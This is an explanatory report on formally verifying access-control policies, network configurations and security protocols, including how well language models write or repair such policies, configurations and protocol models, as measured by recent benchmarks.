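These proofs are fast enough for routine use. In a sample of one million policy questions, Zelkova answered 99% within 160 milliseconds, according to Backes and colleagues. Amazon's services called it between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. Most of its users never see a formula. Amazon's storage console, for instance, uses Zelkova to label each bucket "Public" or "Not Public".

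Customers can check a property of their own by writing it as another policy. For example, the university might write a boundary policy that allows reading only from its private network. Zelkova then checks whether the real policy allows anything the boundary policy does not, in the same way it compared Loose and Strict.

The built-in checks depend on Amazon's definitions. D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024) explain in *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* that one condition for a policy being "public" is that it admits more than a set number of IP addresses. The proof behind a "Not Public" label therefore relies on a threshold that Amazon chose, and a customer might have preferred a lower one.

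*Stratified abstraction of access control policies* describes another approach, which doesn't require a property. The engine behind Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer condenses a complex policy into a short list of statements about who has access. The solver ensures that the list is accurate, and the owner decides whether those people should have access.

### When the solver has no answer

Solvers cannot answer every question about an access policy. Amazon's policies can contain wildcards, such as * for any run of characters, which make the general problem PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Zelkova runs three solvers in parallel and uses the first answer. One of them, a specialised extension of Z3, was the fastest in only 525 of a million checks that had a solution, but often in cases where the other two would never have finished. If all three time out, or the policy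 contains something Zelkova cannot handle, it returns "unknown".

Google's verifier returns "Inconclusive" if a possible violation depends on a custom function that nobody has described to the solver, such as a company's own routine for rating a request's risk. Google says this avoids stopping a release over a false alarm, but an unproved rule can also go live unless the team treats "Inconclusive" as a failure.

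Nested data, such as lists that contain other lists, are another difficulty. The verifier examines them only to a set depth, so a proof covers data only down to that depth. Users can raise the limit, but checks then take longer. Backes and colleagues criticise an earlier policy checker on similar grounds, because an analysis with such a bound can miss violations beyond it.

Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, avoids many of these gaps by leaving features out. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) describe a language that allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. It has no general loops and only simple text matching. These limits allow a translation into logic that is decidable, meaning a procedure exists that always reaches an answer. The translation is also sound, so any property proved is true of the policy, and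 complete, so every counterexample is real.

In Cedar, a person can belong to a team that itself belongs to another team. Without a rule against circular membership, a solver might return a counterexample in which team A belongs to team B and B belongs to A, which can never happen. Banning such circles among all possible teams would make the problem undecidable. But each policy refers to only a finite number of people, teams and resources, so Cedar's translator adds the ban for those alone, and Cutler and colleagues prove that this is enough. In their tests on three sample applications, translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

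AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives an example of a mistake that automated analysis can catch. A photo-sharing app lets people view their own photos and other people's image files that are not private. A developer splits this rule into three: owners may view their photos, anyone may view image files, and nobody may view private files. The new version is easier to read and seems equivalent, but the tool reports that it is less permissive. Because a "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule, owners can no longer see their own private photos.

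The translator could have bugs of its own, so Amazon wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, and proved it correct. The engine that makes the live decisions is a separate program, written in Rust, and is checked against the proved Lean model only by testing. Cutler and colleagues compared the two on large numbers of random inputs and by 2024 had found nearly two dozen bugs.

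### Data the proof takes for granted

A proof about a policy assumes that the data the policy receives are correct. Cutler and colleagues' theorem covers all well-formed data that fit the schema, a list of the types of users, resources and attributes in an application. A rule in their sample to-do app lets the owner of a list do anything with it. If the app records the wrong owner, Cedar will give that person full control of the list, and every proof about the policy will still be valid. Similarly, Google's invariant about privileged workloads offers no protection if an attacker can set the "approved" field.

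This matters more when the data come from a language model. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a shopping agent that may apply a bulk discount only for Platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a login token, which the model cannot alter, but the model supplies the quantity. Cedar will refuse the discount if the model reports 49 items, but it cannot check whether a reported count of 50 is correct.

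### Language models with a solver as judge

A solver can also grade a policy written by a language model by comparing it with a correct reference policy written by experts. The solver looks for requests that only the reference allows and requests that only the model's policy allows. If it finds neither kind, the policies are equivalent. If it finds both, they are "incomparable", meaning the model's policy is too loose in some places and too strict in others.

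In *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025) ran this comparison on 47 Amazon policies written by GPT-4, an older model. When the request was loosely worded in ordinary English, most of the results were incomparable with the reference. Requests in a structured notation that named each user, action and resource gave a more precise policy in most cases.

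Later models did much better. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) asked models to explain 587 real policies in words and then, in a fresh session, to rebuild each policy from the explanation alone. Models without a reasoning mode produced an equivalent policy 15.4% to 45.8% of the time. Most reasoning models did so 86.4% to 93.7% of the time, but one, a Claude model, reached only 36.0%. These explanations were probably more detailed than a manager's one-sentence request, so results in everyday use could be worse.

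The same reasoning models often failed to predict whether a policy would allow a particular request. Given a policy and 20 requests, half of which the policy allowed, they were right only 59.1% to 67.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. On this evidence, asking one of these models to review a policy is a poor substitute for running a solver.

Vatsa, Hall and Eiers also describe a paradox. If an administrator can supply a complete and unambiguous specification, existing tools can turn it into a policy without a language model. If the specification is ambiguous, the administrator has nothing to check the model's policy against. This is a good argument against proving a whole policy correct, but a weaker one against proving single properties. A solver can still check the rule that no unapproved privileged workload may enter production, even though that rule leaves most of the policy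 unspecified.

Some checks need no specification. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that turns plain-language descriptions into Cedar policies, which control the tools AI agents may use. A language model drafts the policy, and Cedar's analysis checks the draft for signs of a mistake. It would catch a rule for customers who are both Gold and Platinum, which can never apply, or a rule for orders of "at least 100 or fewer than 100" items, which always applies. AWS reports that this feedback significantly improves accuracy, but gives no figure. A draft that offers refunds to the wrong tier of customers would pass, because it contains no contradiction.

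Solvers can also guide repairs. *CloudFix* (2025) combined language models with a solver to repair 282 real Amazon policies, and found that pointing the model to the faulty part significantly improved accuracy. It also suggests using the solver's results as a reward in training, since they take little computation.

Checking a policy against its users' needs requires knowing what those needs are. In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for them in the code, comments and documentation of 228 public software projects. Some models wrote a policy from this material, and different models wrote test requests with the expected decisions. After automatic repairs, 99% to 100% of the new policies passed their language's own checker, which 40.6% to 55.7% of the developers' policies had failed. The new policies gave the expected decision on 98.2% to 99.6% of the tests in the OpenFGA language,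 82.0% to 86.5% in Cedar and 76.3% to 80.2% in Rego.

These results come from imperfect tests and do not prove that a policy is correct. Human reviewers judged 91.5% to 96.9% of a sample of the tests to be correct. Mostofa and colleagues also point out that the two groups of models worked from the same material and could have made the same mistakes, so their agreement does not establish that a policy is right.

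*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) uses proof to check access policies written by a language model. The system first breaks the written requirements into small statements, and a person or a second model approves each one. It uses the approved statements to calculate a "floor", the requests that the policy must allow, and a "ceiling", the most that it may allow. A language model then writes the policy, and a solver checks it against both. If a check fails, the model receives an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy, with a counterexample where there is one. In an example about a music app, the researchers removed a ban on downloading unreleased tracks, and the solver returned a request in which the album's producer downloads one.

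The feedback helped. On 100 tasks where GPT-5.5 was given the target, it met the target 84 times with only one attempt, 94 times when it could revise its work using the solver's ordinary messages, and all 100 times when it was also told which way to change the policy.

A harder test used 200 written requirements, each with a hidden reference policy. The model GPT-6-Luna wrote a policy equivalent to the reference in 132 cases (66%) on its own and in 178 cases (89%) with AutoCedar. The requirements were more explicit than most real ones, because a language model had written them from structured specifications.

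Of the other 22 runs, three did not finish. The remaining 19 produced policies that passed every check against their own floor and ceiling but differed from the reference, because the floor or ceiling was wrong. In 17 of these 19, the floor required the policy to allow requests that the reference forbids, so the solver certified a policy that was too permissive.

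## Can a network configuration be checked before it goes live?

Whether a packet crosses a network depends on many devices at once, whereas an access policy's decision depends only on the policy and the request. Routers, the devices that pass packets along, continually exchange information about which blocks of addresses they can reach. Each router automatically selects the best routes it receives and records them in a forwarding table, which gives the outgoing link for each block. The tables depend on the configuration files of all the routers together, on which links are working, and on what neighbouring networks announce.

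Suppose a company keeps its databases at 10.0.3.0/24, behind router R3, and its offices are behind router R1. An administrator puts a filter on R1's link to R3 that allows only remote login, on port 22. A solver could prove that the filter is correct. But R1 and R3 also connect through a third router, R2, and those links have no filter. If the route through R2 becomes as good as the direct one, R1 spreads its traffic over both, and the databases receive packets through R2 that the filter should have blocked. The cause could be a new link cost in R2's configuration file, which contains no reference to the databases or the filter.

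Experienced engineers misjudge such effects too. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) describes an engineer who expected to edit two devices to change how a network connected to its internet provider. After several rounds of checking with Batfish, which analyses configurations before anyone applies them, the engineer found that ten devices needed changes.

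### From configuration files to packets

Batfish works in four steps:

1. It parses every router's file into a common format, since each manufacturer has its own configuration language.
2. It simulates the exchange of routes. In each round, routers take in their neighbours' new routes, apply their own policies and keep the best ones, until nothing changes.
3. It builds each router's forwarding table from the result.
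4. It calculates which packets can travel from one place to another.

For the company above, the last step starts with every packet that could enter R1 from the offices. R1's forwarding table sends those addressed to 10.0.3.0/24 down two links. The filter on the direct link lets through only packets for port 22, but R2 receives the whole set and passes it on to R3. Batfish combines what arrives at R3 by either path, so the result includes packets for every port. If the administrator asked whether anything except remote login can reach the databases, Batfish would return a counterexample, such as a web request on port 443. It also shows a packet that behaves as intended, which helps the administrator see why the two are treated differently.

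Batfish stores each set of packets as a binary decision diagram rather than listing the packets one by one. The diagram is a chart of yes-or-no questions about the bits in a packet's header, with identical parts stored only once. The largest network Brown and colleagues tested had 2,735 devices and nearly 16 million routes. Batfish could process it and answer 100 questions about reachability in about five minutes on a laptop.

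Some networks can settle into more than one state. If two border routers each prefer to send traffic through the other, the final routes depend on which of them receives an outside announcement first. Batfish fixes the order of events to give the same answer every time, so it can miss another state the real network might reach. *Exploring Multiple Converged States of Network Configurations* (2026) proposes a search for such states that flips each link in turn, and proves that the search is complete if only one link can switch the network from one state to another.

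### Draft, check, repair

A verifier can also help a language model correct its work between drafts. In *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?*, Mondal, Tang and colleagues (2023) tried this with GPT-4, which by itself produced promising drafts with egregious errors. The model drafts a configuration, verifiers check it, and a script turns each error into an English instruction for the next draft. A person steps in only when the model gets stuck. The researchers had no programming access to GPT-4, so they pasted the instructions in by hand.

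One task was to translate a Cisco router's configuration into the language used by Juniper, another manufacturer. This took 20 automatic prompts and 2 written by a person. The other task was to configure six routers so that a customer could reach several internet providers, but the providers could not reach one another through the network. This took 12 automatic prompts and 2 human ones. These counts come from single runs, and they overstate the labour saved if a person would have fixed several errors with one prompt.

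When the researchers gave GPT-4 the whole policy at once and then, as feedback, a packet that violated it, the model went back and forth between wrong strategies. It did better when they gave it a separate task for each router and told it which filter on that router was faulty.

Even local feedback sometimes failed. The plan for the providers was to label each route according to the provider it came from, and to withhold labelled routes from the other providers. GPT-4 wrote a filter that amounted to this:

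```
withhold a route if it has label 3 AND label 4 AND label 5 AND label 6
```

The filter joined these labels with AND when it needed OR, so it matched only routes that had all of them. A route from one provider has only one, so the filter withheld nothing. Batfish supplied a counterexample, but GPT-4 did not correct the filter until a person told it to put each label in a separate rule. GPT-4 also reintroduced errors that it had already fixed, so every new draft needed a complete check.

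### Limiting what the model can write

Many of GPT-4's errors were in the syntax of the router languages. A model can't make such errors if it never writes the commands. In the New York University firewall prototype, described in *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (Taghiyev and Aslanbayli, 2025), the model only fills in a structured record. One call to a language model matches names such as "HR laptops" to known groups of addresses, and another fills in the record's fixed fields. A compiler then translates the record into commands for a Palo Alto firewall, and always produces the same commands from the same record.

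The format also makes it easier to support several manufacturers. *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025) uses one model for the common format and a separate compiler for each router language. Before anything is compiled, a program can check a record in this format for missing fields, wrong types and out-of-range numbers.

Most of the firewall prototype's further checks only produce warnings. The exception is a "safety gate", which blocks incomplete rules and any rule that allows traffic from any source to any destination. As described, the gate would accept a complete rule that opened port 22 on one server to the whole internet, because that rule has a specific destination. The prototype runs Batfish last, and only to check that the commands parse and that the objects they refer to exist. Taghiyev and Aslanbayli leave checking which packets get through for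 future work.

The prototype passed about 85% of the hand-written tests, which required an exact match with the expected record and commands. Most of the failures came from ambiguous requests or unusual cases in Palo Alto's syntax. A request that mentions "Payroll", for example, could mean an internal server or an outside service, and the model may pick the wrong one.

### Repairing 231 broken networks

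Repairing a large network is harder than writing one firewall rule. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) presents Cornetto, a collection of 231 repair problems. Companies keep their real configurations secret, so the researchers made their own. They took maps of real networks with 20 to 754 routers, generated a working configuration for each, and inserted faults of 27 types. One type turns a rule that permits routes into one that denies them, and another gives two routers the same address.

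The team used each fault alone and also 50 mixtures of two to eight faults, chosen so that every workable pair of faults occurred together at least once. It placed each of these 77 cases in a small, a medium and a large network, giving 231 problems. On average, the faults changed 0.44% of the configuration lines and 6.8% of the network's properties. In the worst case, they changed almost half of the properties.

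The researchers defined a correct repair by having Batfish simulate the healthy network and deriving a list of its properties, about 12,700 on average. A property might be that router A can reach a certain block of addresses, that it cannot reach them, or that its traffic always passes through router C. This list treats everything the healthy network did as intended. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a company's existing network may allow access that nobody wants.

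Each model received the faulty files, a map of the network and a list of the broken properties, and had to answer in a single attempt. A repair was fully correct only if it restored every broken property and broke no others. Two other scores measure how much a repair fixed and how much it broke. If 100 properties are broken, and a repair restores 60 but breaks 10 new ones, both scores are calculated out of 110, the original 100 plus the 10 new ones. The fix score is 60/110, or 55%, and the regression rate is 10/110, or 9%. The regression rate therefore measures the amount of new damage, not the share of repairs that caused any.

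| Model | Fully correct repairs | Fix score | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 57.8% | 8.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 24.3% | 44.2% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.2% | 55.4% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 22.9% | 45.4% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% | 47.2% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.9% | 33.9% | 12.8% |

Claude 4.5 Opus fixed less than GPT-5.2 but did less than half as much new damage, and the two had almost the same share of fully correct repairs. All the models did worse as the networks grew. When there were several faults, they often stopped after finding only some of them. There is no human baseline, and stronger models have come out since, so the table is better evidence of how difficult the task is than of what AI can do in late 2026.

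The models in this test could not check their work. *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) used the same 231 problems but let four mostly smaller models work as agents, which could open files as needed and edit them over up to 30 steps. Even without a verifier, this improved fix scores by 12% on average and regression rates by 17%. The researchers then gave two of the models access to Batfish during the repair. The results for GPT-5 mini are below, alongside its score from the original test.

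| How GPT-5 mini worked | Fix score | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, in the original test | 33.9% | 12.8% |
| Agent without a verifier | 45.2% | 4.4% |
| Agent with a verifier | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| Agent with a verifier and all files supplied at the start | 49.1% | 1.3% |

The verifier cut new damage by about 70%, but the model also fixed less, perhaps because the extra checks made its changes more conservative. Supplying all the files at the start more than made up for this loss. The verifier improved both scores for the other model, Qwen3.5-9B, but that model's fix score reached only 20%.

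The verifier tested the same properties that determined the final score, so the agents had a better specification than most companies could provide. Some regressions remained because agents could submit repairs the verifier had flagged as harmful, and because unfinished work was submitted automatically when an agent ran out of steps. A company could avoid both problems by checking every repair and rejecting any that breaks a listed property.

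### When the simulation is wrong

All these checks assume that real routers behave as Batfish predicts. Brown and colleagues found that most discrepancies came from behaviour that manufacturers had not documented. For example, a configuration may tell a router to filter a neighbour's routes with a policy that nobody has defined. The router might then accept all the routes or none, and the manual doesn't cover this case. The Batfish team builds small test networks with real router software and compares the results with Batfish's predictions every day. This has greatly reduced prediction errors but can't rule them out.

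Krentsel, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification*, give an example with three routers in a row. Part of one router's configuration, slightly simplified, was:

```
interface Ethernet2
  ip address 100.64.0.1/31
  no switchport
```

The last line lets the connection have an IP address. Batfish required this line to come first, so it ignored the address and reported that packets from the second router to the first would be lost. The real software, made by Arista, accepted the lines in either order, and the packets arrived.

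Here the mistake caused a false alarm, but it could be much worse for security. If the administrator had wanted to keep those two routers apart, Batfish would have wrongly reported that no packet could get through.

The tool often cannot analyse a network at all. Krentsel and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, tried Batfish on 1,500 production configurations, and it could not parse any of them because they used unsupported features. They also surveyed 30 network engineers, only 30% of whom had ever tried to use verification. Among those who knew the tools, 74% cited missing support for their protocols or features as a main barrier. The survey was small and recruited partly through online forums and personal contacts, but its results agree with the researchers' own experience.

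### Running the real router software

Krentsel and colleagues propose replacing the simulation with emulation, running the manufacturers' own router software on ordinary servers. Their prototype loads the configurations into these virtual routers, waits until the routes settle and copies out the forwarding tables. Batfish then analyses the tables as usual, so the check still covers every possible packet.

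This method can handle features that Batfish does not model, such as MPLS, a way of steering traffic along preset paths. It can also reveal faults in the router software itself. On the researchers' network, a router from one manufacturer once sent an unusual but valid announcement that crashed another manufacturer's routing software and led to a partial outage. A simulation that uses a single idealised version of each protocol cannot reproduce such a crash.

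Emulation needs more computing power than simulation, but a manageable amount. The researchers ran up to 60 virtual routers on one machine and 1,000 on a cluster of 17. A copy of a 30-router section of a production network took 12 to 17 minutes to start, then about 3 minutes to settle after receiving its configuration and millions of recorded routes. Emulation cannot detect faults in the physical hardware and may miss faults that depend on timing.

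Benchmarks for AI agents have also begun to use emulation. *A Framework to Evaluate LLM Agents for Network Configuration* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes 40 tasks in which an agent must configure virtual routers so that the network passes tests of its behaviour, such as whether a filter blocks simulated traffic. *NetConfArena* (2026), a similar benchmark, explains that such tests are needed because a router may accept a command that does not produce the intended behaviour.

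More fundamentally, each run covers only one state of the network. Suppose the administrator with the exposed databases raises the routing metric for the route through R2, so that R1 uses only the direct link. All the traffic now passes through the filter, and both Batfish and an emulator would report that the network is secure. If the direct link then fails, R1 correctly switches to the route through R2, and the databases are exposed again. To find this fault, someone has to repeat the check with that link down. A network with 300 links has 300 possible single failures, 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples.

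Symbolic verifiers avoid the repetition by treating each link as a variable that can be up or down and using an SMT solver to search all the combinations at once. But they need a mathematical model of how routers choose routes, which experts have had to write by hand. In *Self-evolving network verifiers* (Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever, 2026), a coding agent extends the model instead, and a program compares the model's predictions with the routes from a trusted reference, such as an emulator. The first agent receives each disagreement as a counterexample, while a second agent looks for new cases that might expose an error.

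The agents added three features to a small verifier for about $19 to $42 per run. Every final version agreed with its reference on all of its tests, which numbered between 544 and 648. For one feature, the agents first followed the published internet standard and learned only from the counterexamples that the reference compared routes in a different order.

For two of the three features, however, the reference was Batfish, so the agents may have copied Batfish's mistakes along with its correct behaviour. Only the third was tested against running router software. The researchers also stress that passing the tests shows correct behaviour only in the cases tested. A verifier built this way can prove claims about millions of combinations of failures, but the proof depends on a model that was compared with real router software, or with another model, in a few hundred cases.

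### What each line has to do

Operators still have to maintain a configuration after it passes verification, and a passing result does not show which lines they can safely change. *Explainable Network Verification via Localized Subspecification* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents SpecLens, which calculates the conditions each line must meet for a verified property to remain true.

Their example is a company that must not announce any private addresses in the block 10.0.0.0/16 to the outside world. A list identifies the routes to withhold, and either of these lines would pass verification:

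```
permit 10.0.0.0/16 ge 16
permit 10.0.0.0/8 ge 8
```

"Permit" here means that a route is on the list, and "ge" sets the minimum prefix length (the number after the slash). The second line covers 256 times as many addresses and would also withhold legitimate routes. For a line of the form `permit p ge n`, SpecLens gives the condition that p must include all of 10.0.0.0/16 and n must be at most 16. This shows the operator that the second line is broader than it needs to be.

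To derive such a condition, SpecLens first simulates the verified network and records which routes each router receives and chooses. It then replaces one value in the configuration with an unknown, and a solver works out which values would leave the router's choices unchanged. If every value would, the line does not affect the property. SpecLens examined roughly 90,000 locations in the configuration of Internet2, a real network, and found conditions for only 1.8% of them, so an operator would know which locations to check. The analysis took 10 minutes on average.

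Any single change that meets its condition is safe if the verifier's model is accurate. A change that violates its condition may also be safe, because the network could settle on different routes that still satisfy the property. Several changes made at once must be checked together. For example, if two lines both accept a necessary route, an operator can delete either one, but deleting both would lose the route. SpecLens warns about this when someone edits several places on the same router.

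Zhang and colleagues tested SpecLens with 15 professional operators and 8 graduate students, who judged which proposed edits were safe. With the tool, their accuracy was 52% higher and they took 23% less time. The accuracy gain was statistically significant only for the two harder tasks, and the time saving only for one of them. Professionals gained less than students (39% against 164%), mainly because they already did better than students without the tool. Participants gave SpecLens a usability score of 62, below the usual benchmark of 68.

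Participants could also use AI assistants. One operator asked an assistant about a line in a routing policy. The assistant correctly explained what the line did but missed that another part of the configuration depended on it, and the operator approved an unsafe change. When participants also gave the assistants SpecLens's conditions, answers that had been wrong became correct. SpecLens so far covers only routing, not firewall rules or packet filters, so it could not explain the filter in front of the company's databases.

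## Can an AI-written security protocol be proved secure?

Security protocols are harder to analyse than router and firewall settings, which stay the same while an attacker probes them. An attacker can take part in a protocol, for instance by starting sessions, holding messages back, or passing one person's reply to someone else. Researchers have still proved many protocols secure, and such a proof works the same way whether a person or a language model designed the protocol. But the proof applies to a formal model of the protocol, which someone has to write correctly, and language models have started to write these formal models too.

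Most automated proofs use the symbolic model, in which the attacker controls the network but cannot break the cryptography itself. Without the right key, an encrypted message is like a sealed box, which the attacker can store or pass on but not open. Blanchet (2022), in *The security protocol verifier ProVerif and its major recent improvements*, traces this model to papers by Needham and Schroeder in 1978 and Dolev and Yao in 1983. It reduces the attacker's abilities to a few rules:

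- a message and a key give the encrypted message;
- an encrypted message and the matching key give the message;
- the attacker can join messages together and take joined messages apart.

### Three messages and a dishonest user

Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, proposed a protocol that lets two people on a network confirm each other's identity. It uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with Bob's public key but only Bob has the secret key that decrypts it. It also uses nonces, which are random numbers created for a single session. Four of the protocol's seven messages only fetch public keys. The other three are:

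```
1.  Alice -> Bob     {Na, Alice} for Bob
2.  Bob -> Alice     {Na, Nb} for Alice
3.  Alice -> Bob     {Nb} for Bob
```

Here, "{...} for Bob" means that the sender encrypts the contents with Bob's public key. Na is Alice's nonce, and Nb is Bob's. Only Bob can open the first message, so Alice concludes that whoever returns Na must be Bob. Only Alice can open the second, so Bob concludes that whoever returns Nb must be Alice.

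Bob's conclusion is wrong. Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, showed that a dishonest user of the network, here called Ivan, can impersonate Alice if she starts an ordinary session with him:

```
Alice -> Ivan              {Na, Alice} for Ivan
Ivan (as Alice) -> Bob     {Na, Alice} for Bob
Bob -> Alice               {Na, Nb} for Alice     (Ivan intercepts this)
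Ivan -> Alice              {Na, Nb} for Alice     (the same message)
Alice -> Ivan              {Nb} for Ivan
Ivan (as Alice) -> Bob     {Nb} for Bob
```

Ivan cannot decrypt Bob's reply, but Alice can, and it has the form she expects from Ivan. She decrypts it and sends Nb back to Ivan, who encrypts it for Bob. Bob now believes he is talking to Alice. If Bob is a bank that accepts the two nonces as proof of identity for the rest of the session, Ivan can order a transfer of £1,000 from Alice's account to his own.

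Lowe's repair adds Bob's name to the second message, which becomes {Bob, Na, Nb} encrypted for Alice. If Ivan passes this on, Alice finds Bob's name where she expects Ivan's and stops.

### Seventeen years without an alarm

Needham and Schroeder warned at the end of their paper that such protocols are prone to "extremely subtle errors" that normal operation is unlikely to reveal. In Lowe's attack, Alice and Bob each see a normal session in which every message has the right form, so tests between honest users would not have exposed the flaw.

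Needham later worked with Michael Burrows and Martín Abadi on a logic for deriving what the participants in a protocol are entitled to believe. They used it to prove this protocol correct, so the proof also missed the flaw. Meadows, in *Analyzing the Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol*, explains that the logic assumes that participants do not divulge secrets. Ivan divulges one when he encrypts the nonce Alice sent him for Bob. In *A Logic of Authentication*, Burrows, Abadi and Needham state that they make "no attempt to deal with the authentication of an untrustworthy principal", a principal being a participant. Their proof covered attacks by outsiders on honest participants, but not attacks by a dishonest participant such as Ivan.

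### How a tool finds the attack

Lowe also showed that a program could find the attack. *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* models Alice, Bob and the intruder, Ivan, as three small processes. Ivan's state consists of the nonces he knows and the encrypted messages he could not open, and at each step he can do anything these allow. Bob must finish a session with Alice only if she started one with him. FDR, a program that compares a system's possible sequences of events with the permitted ones, found a sequence in which Bob finished a session with Alice although she had started one only with Ivan.

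FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol. But the search covered only one session per honest participant, and some attacks might need more. Lowe therefore proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on the small one.

Newer tools can cover any number of sessions automatically. One of the best known is Tamarin, which Basin, Cremers and colleagues describe in *Symbolically Analyzing Security Protocols using TAMARIN*. The user writes the protocol as a set of rules, each of which replaces some facts about the current state with others, and writes the security properties as statements about the order of events, called lemmas. Tamarin then works backwards from a violation. For the three messages above, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

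1. Suppose Bob has finished a session with Alice, but Alice never started one with Bob.
2. Bob must have received Nb, which he had sent out only in a message for Alice. So Alice must have opened that message and sent Nb to her own partner in the session.
3. By assumption, her partner was not Bob.
4. In the original protocol, her partner could have been Ivan. The search fills in the remaining steps and returns Lowe's attack.
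5. In the repaired protocol, Alice accepts a reply only if it contains her partner's name, and this reply contains Bob's. Her partner must therefore have been Bob, which contradicts step 3. No other case is left, so the property is proved.

"Proved for any number of sessions" means the property holds however many times Alice, Bob and others run the protocol at once, and in whatever order the attacker mixes their messages.

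Blanchet's tool ProVerif translates the protocol into implications about what the attacker can obtain. For example, an attacker who has {Na, Alice} for Bob can obtain {Na, Nb} for Alice by sending Bob the first message and intercepting his reply. A secret is safe if no chain of implications leads to it. The attacker may use each implication any number of times, so this result covers any number of sessions.

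The same feature can produce false alarms. In one of Blanchet's examples, Alice encrypts a secret with two keys, k1 and k2, both of which are needed to decrypt it. She also sends k1 and k2 separately, each encrypted with a third key that Bob has. Bob will decrypt one message for anybody and then stop. An attacker can use him to obtain k1 or k2, but not both, so the secret is safe. ProVerif's implications do not record that Bob answers only once, so ProVerif uses his step twice and derives the secret. It cannot turn this derivation into a real attack, so the result is inconclusive. Such failures seem to be rare. In the experiments in *Automatic Verification of Correspondences* (2008), ProVerif proved every protocol that was correct.

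### When the search does not end

A tool that verifies protocols may also run forever. *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols* (2017), a tutorial, explains that a program can always determine whether a protocol keeps a secret if there is a fixed limit on the number of sessions. Without a limit, the problem is undecidable, so no program can determine the answer for every protocol.

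Loops often cause difficulty. Suppose a device stores a counter and adds 1 to it at every step. To explain how the counter reached its present value, a backward search looks for the previous step, then the one before that, without end. People instead use induction, proving that the property holds at the start and that each step preserves it. Blanchet shows that ProVerif fails to prove even that such a counter always holds a whole number, but succeeds when the user tells it to try induction. With Tamarin, users can guide the proof by hand.

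Basin and colleagues list 22 results from Tamarin's automatic mode: 15 proofs, 6 attacks and one search that did not end. The other 21 searches each took less than two minutes. The developers selected these results, so the true share of searches that do not end could well be higher. A search that does not end leaves the protocol unproved, but it is not evidence of an attack.

### A file that compiles and a file that is right

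Tools for proving protocols secure need a formal model of the protocol, and few people know how to write one. A language model could write one from a plain-language description, but the result might be a valid model of a different protocol from the one intended.

Suppose a language model writes up the original Needham-Schroeder protocol, including Lowe's flaw, but makes one mistake. Bob sends {Na, Nb}, but the file has Alice expect the nonces in the opposite order. The verification tool accepts the file because it is well formed. But Alice rejects every reply, so Bob can never finish a session with her. The requirement that Bob finishes a session with Alice only if she started one is then trivially true, and the tool would report a proof of security for a protocol that is known to be broken.

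Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how well language models do this work. For *CrypFormBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 700 formal models of cryptographic schemes, 100 for each of seven tools, including Tamarin and ProVerif. They gave nine language models tasks such as writing a complete file from a description, filling in missing parts, and repairing a faulty file. They then ran the tools on the resulting files and recorded separately whether a tool could analyse each file and whether the tool's verdict, safe or unsafe, was right.

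| Task | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: files a tool could analyse | Correct verdicts among these | GPT-4o: files a tool could analyse | Correct verdicts among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a file from a description | 15% | 62% | 5% | 100% |
| Fill in missing parts | 62% | 93% | 36% | 91% |
| Repair a faulty file | 67% | 75% | 48% | 65% |

When Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model overall, wrote files from a description, only about 9% of them both ran and gave the right verdict (0.15 × 0.62). Even a right verdict is weak evidence that a file represents the scheme, because 415 of the 700 reference schemes are safe, so files that always gave the verdict "safe" would be right 59% of the time.

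Many errors came from mixing up the tools' languages. When translating a file from one language to another, models often copied commands that the second tool does not support, and typically fewer than 10% of the translations could run. Other files compiled but lacked a required clause, or unnecessarily encrypted the same data twice, which can make a tool search endlessly. The models could often fix errors that a compiler reported. They did worse with files that compiled but produced the wrong verdict, perhaps because no error message identified the mistake.

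The models in CrypFormBench are old, and they had one attempt without access to the tools. *MASTA* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that works with Tamarin throughout. It uses three agents, all running on the language model Qwen 3.5-plus. One writes the protocol's rules, another writes the security properties, and the third uses Tamarin's latest output to decide which agent should work next and on what. After each new rule, Tamarin checks that an honest session can still run, which would catch the swapped nonces.

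Xiao and colleagues tested MASTA on plain-language descriptions of 10 protocols and 139 variants. They had changed the messages in 101 of the variants without harming security and planted a flaw in the other 38. They compared MASTA with general coding agents that had the same instructions, access to Tamarin and an hour per task. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| What the score measures | MASTA (Qwen 3.5-plus) | Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | Codex (GPT-5.5) |
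|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol steps match the expert model | 0.829 | 0.724 | 0.615 |
| Security properties match the expert's | 0.699 | 0.643 | 0.586 |
| Tamarin's verdicts match | 0.567 | 0.594 | 0.534 |
| Harmless changes appear in the model | 0.745 | 0.758 | 0.757 |
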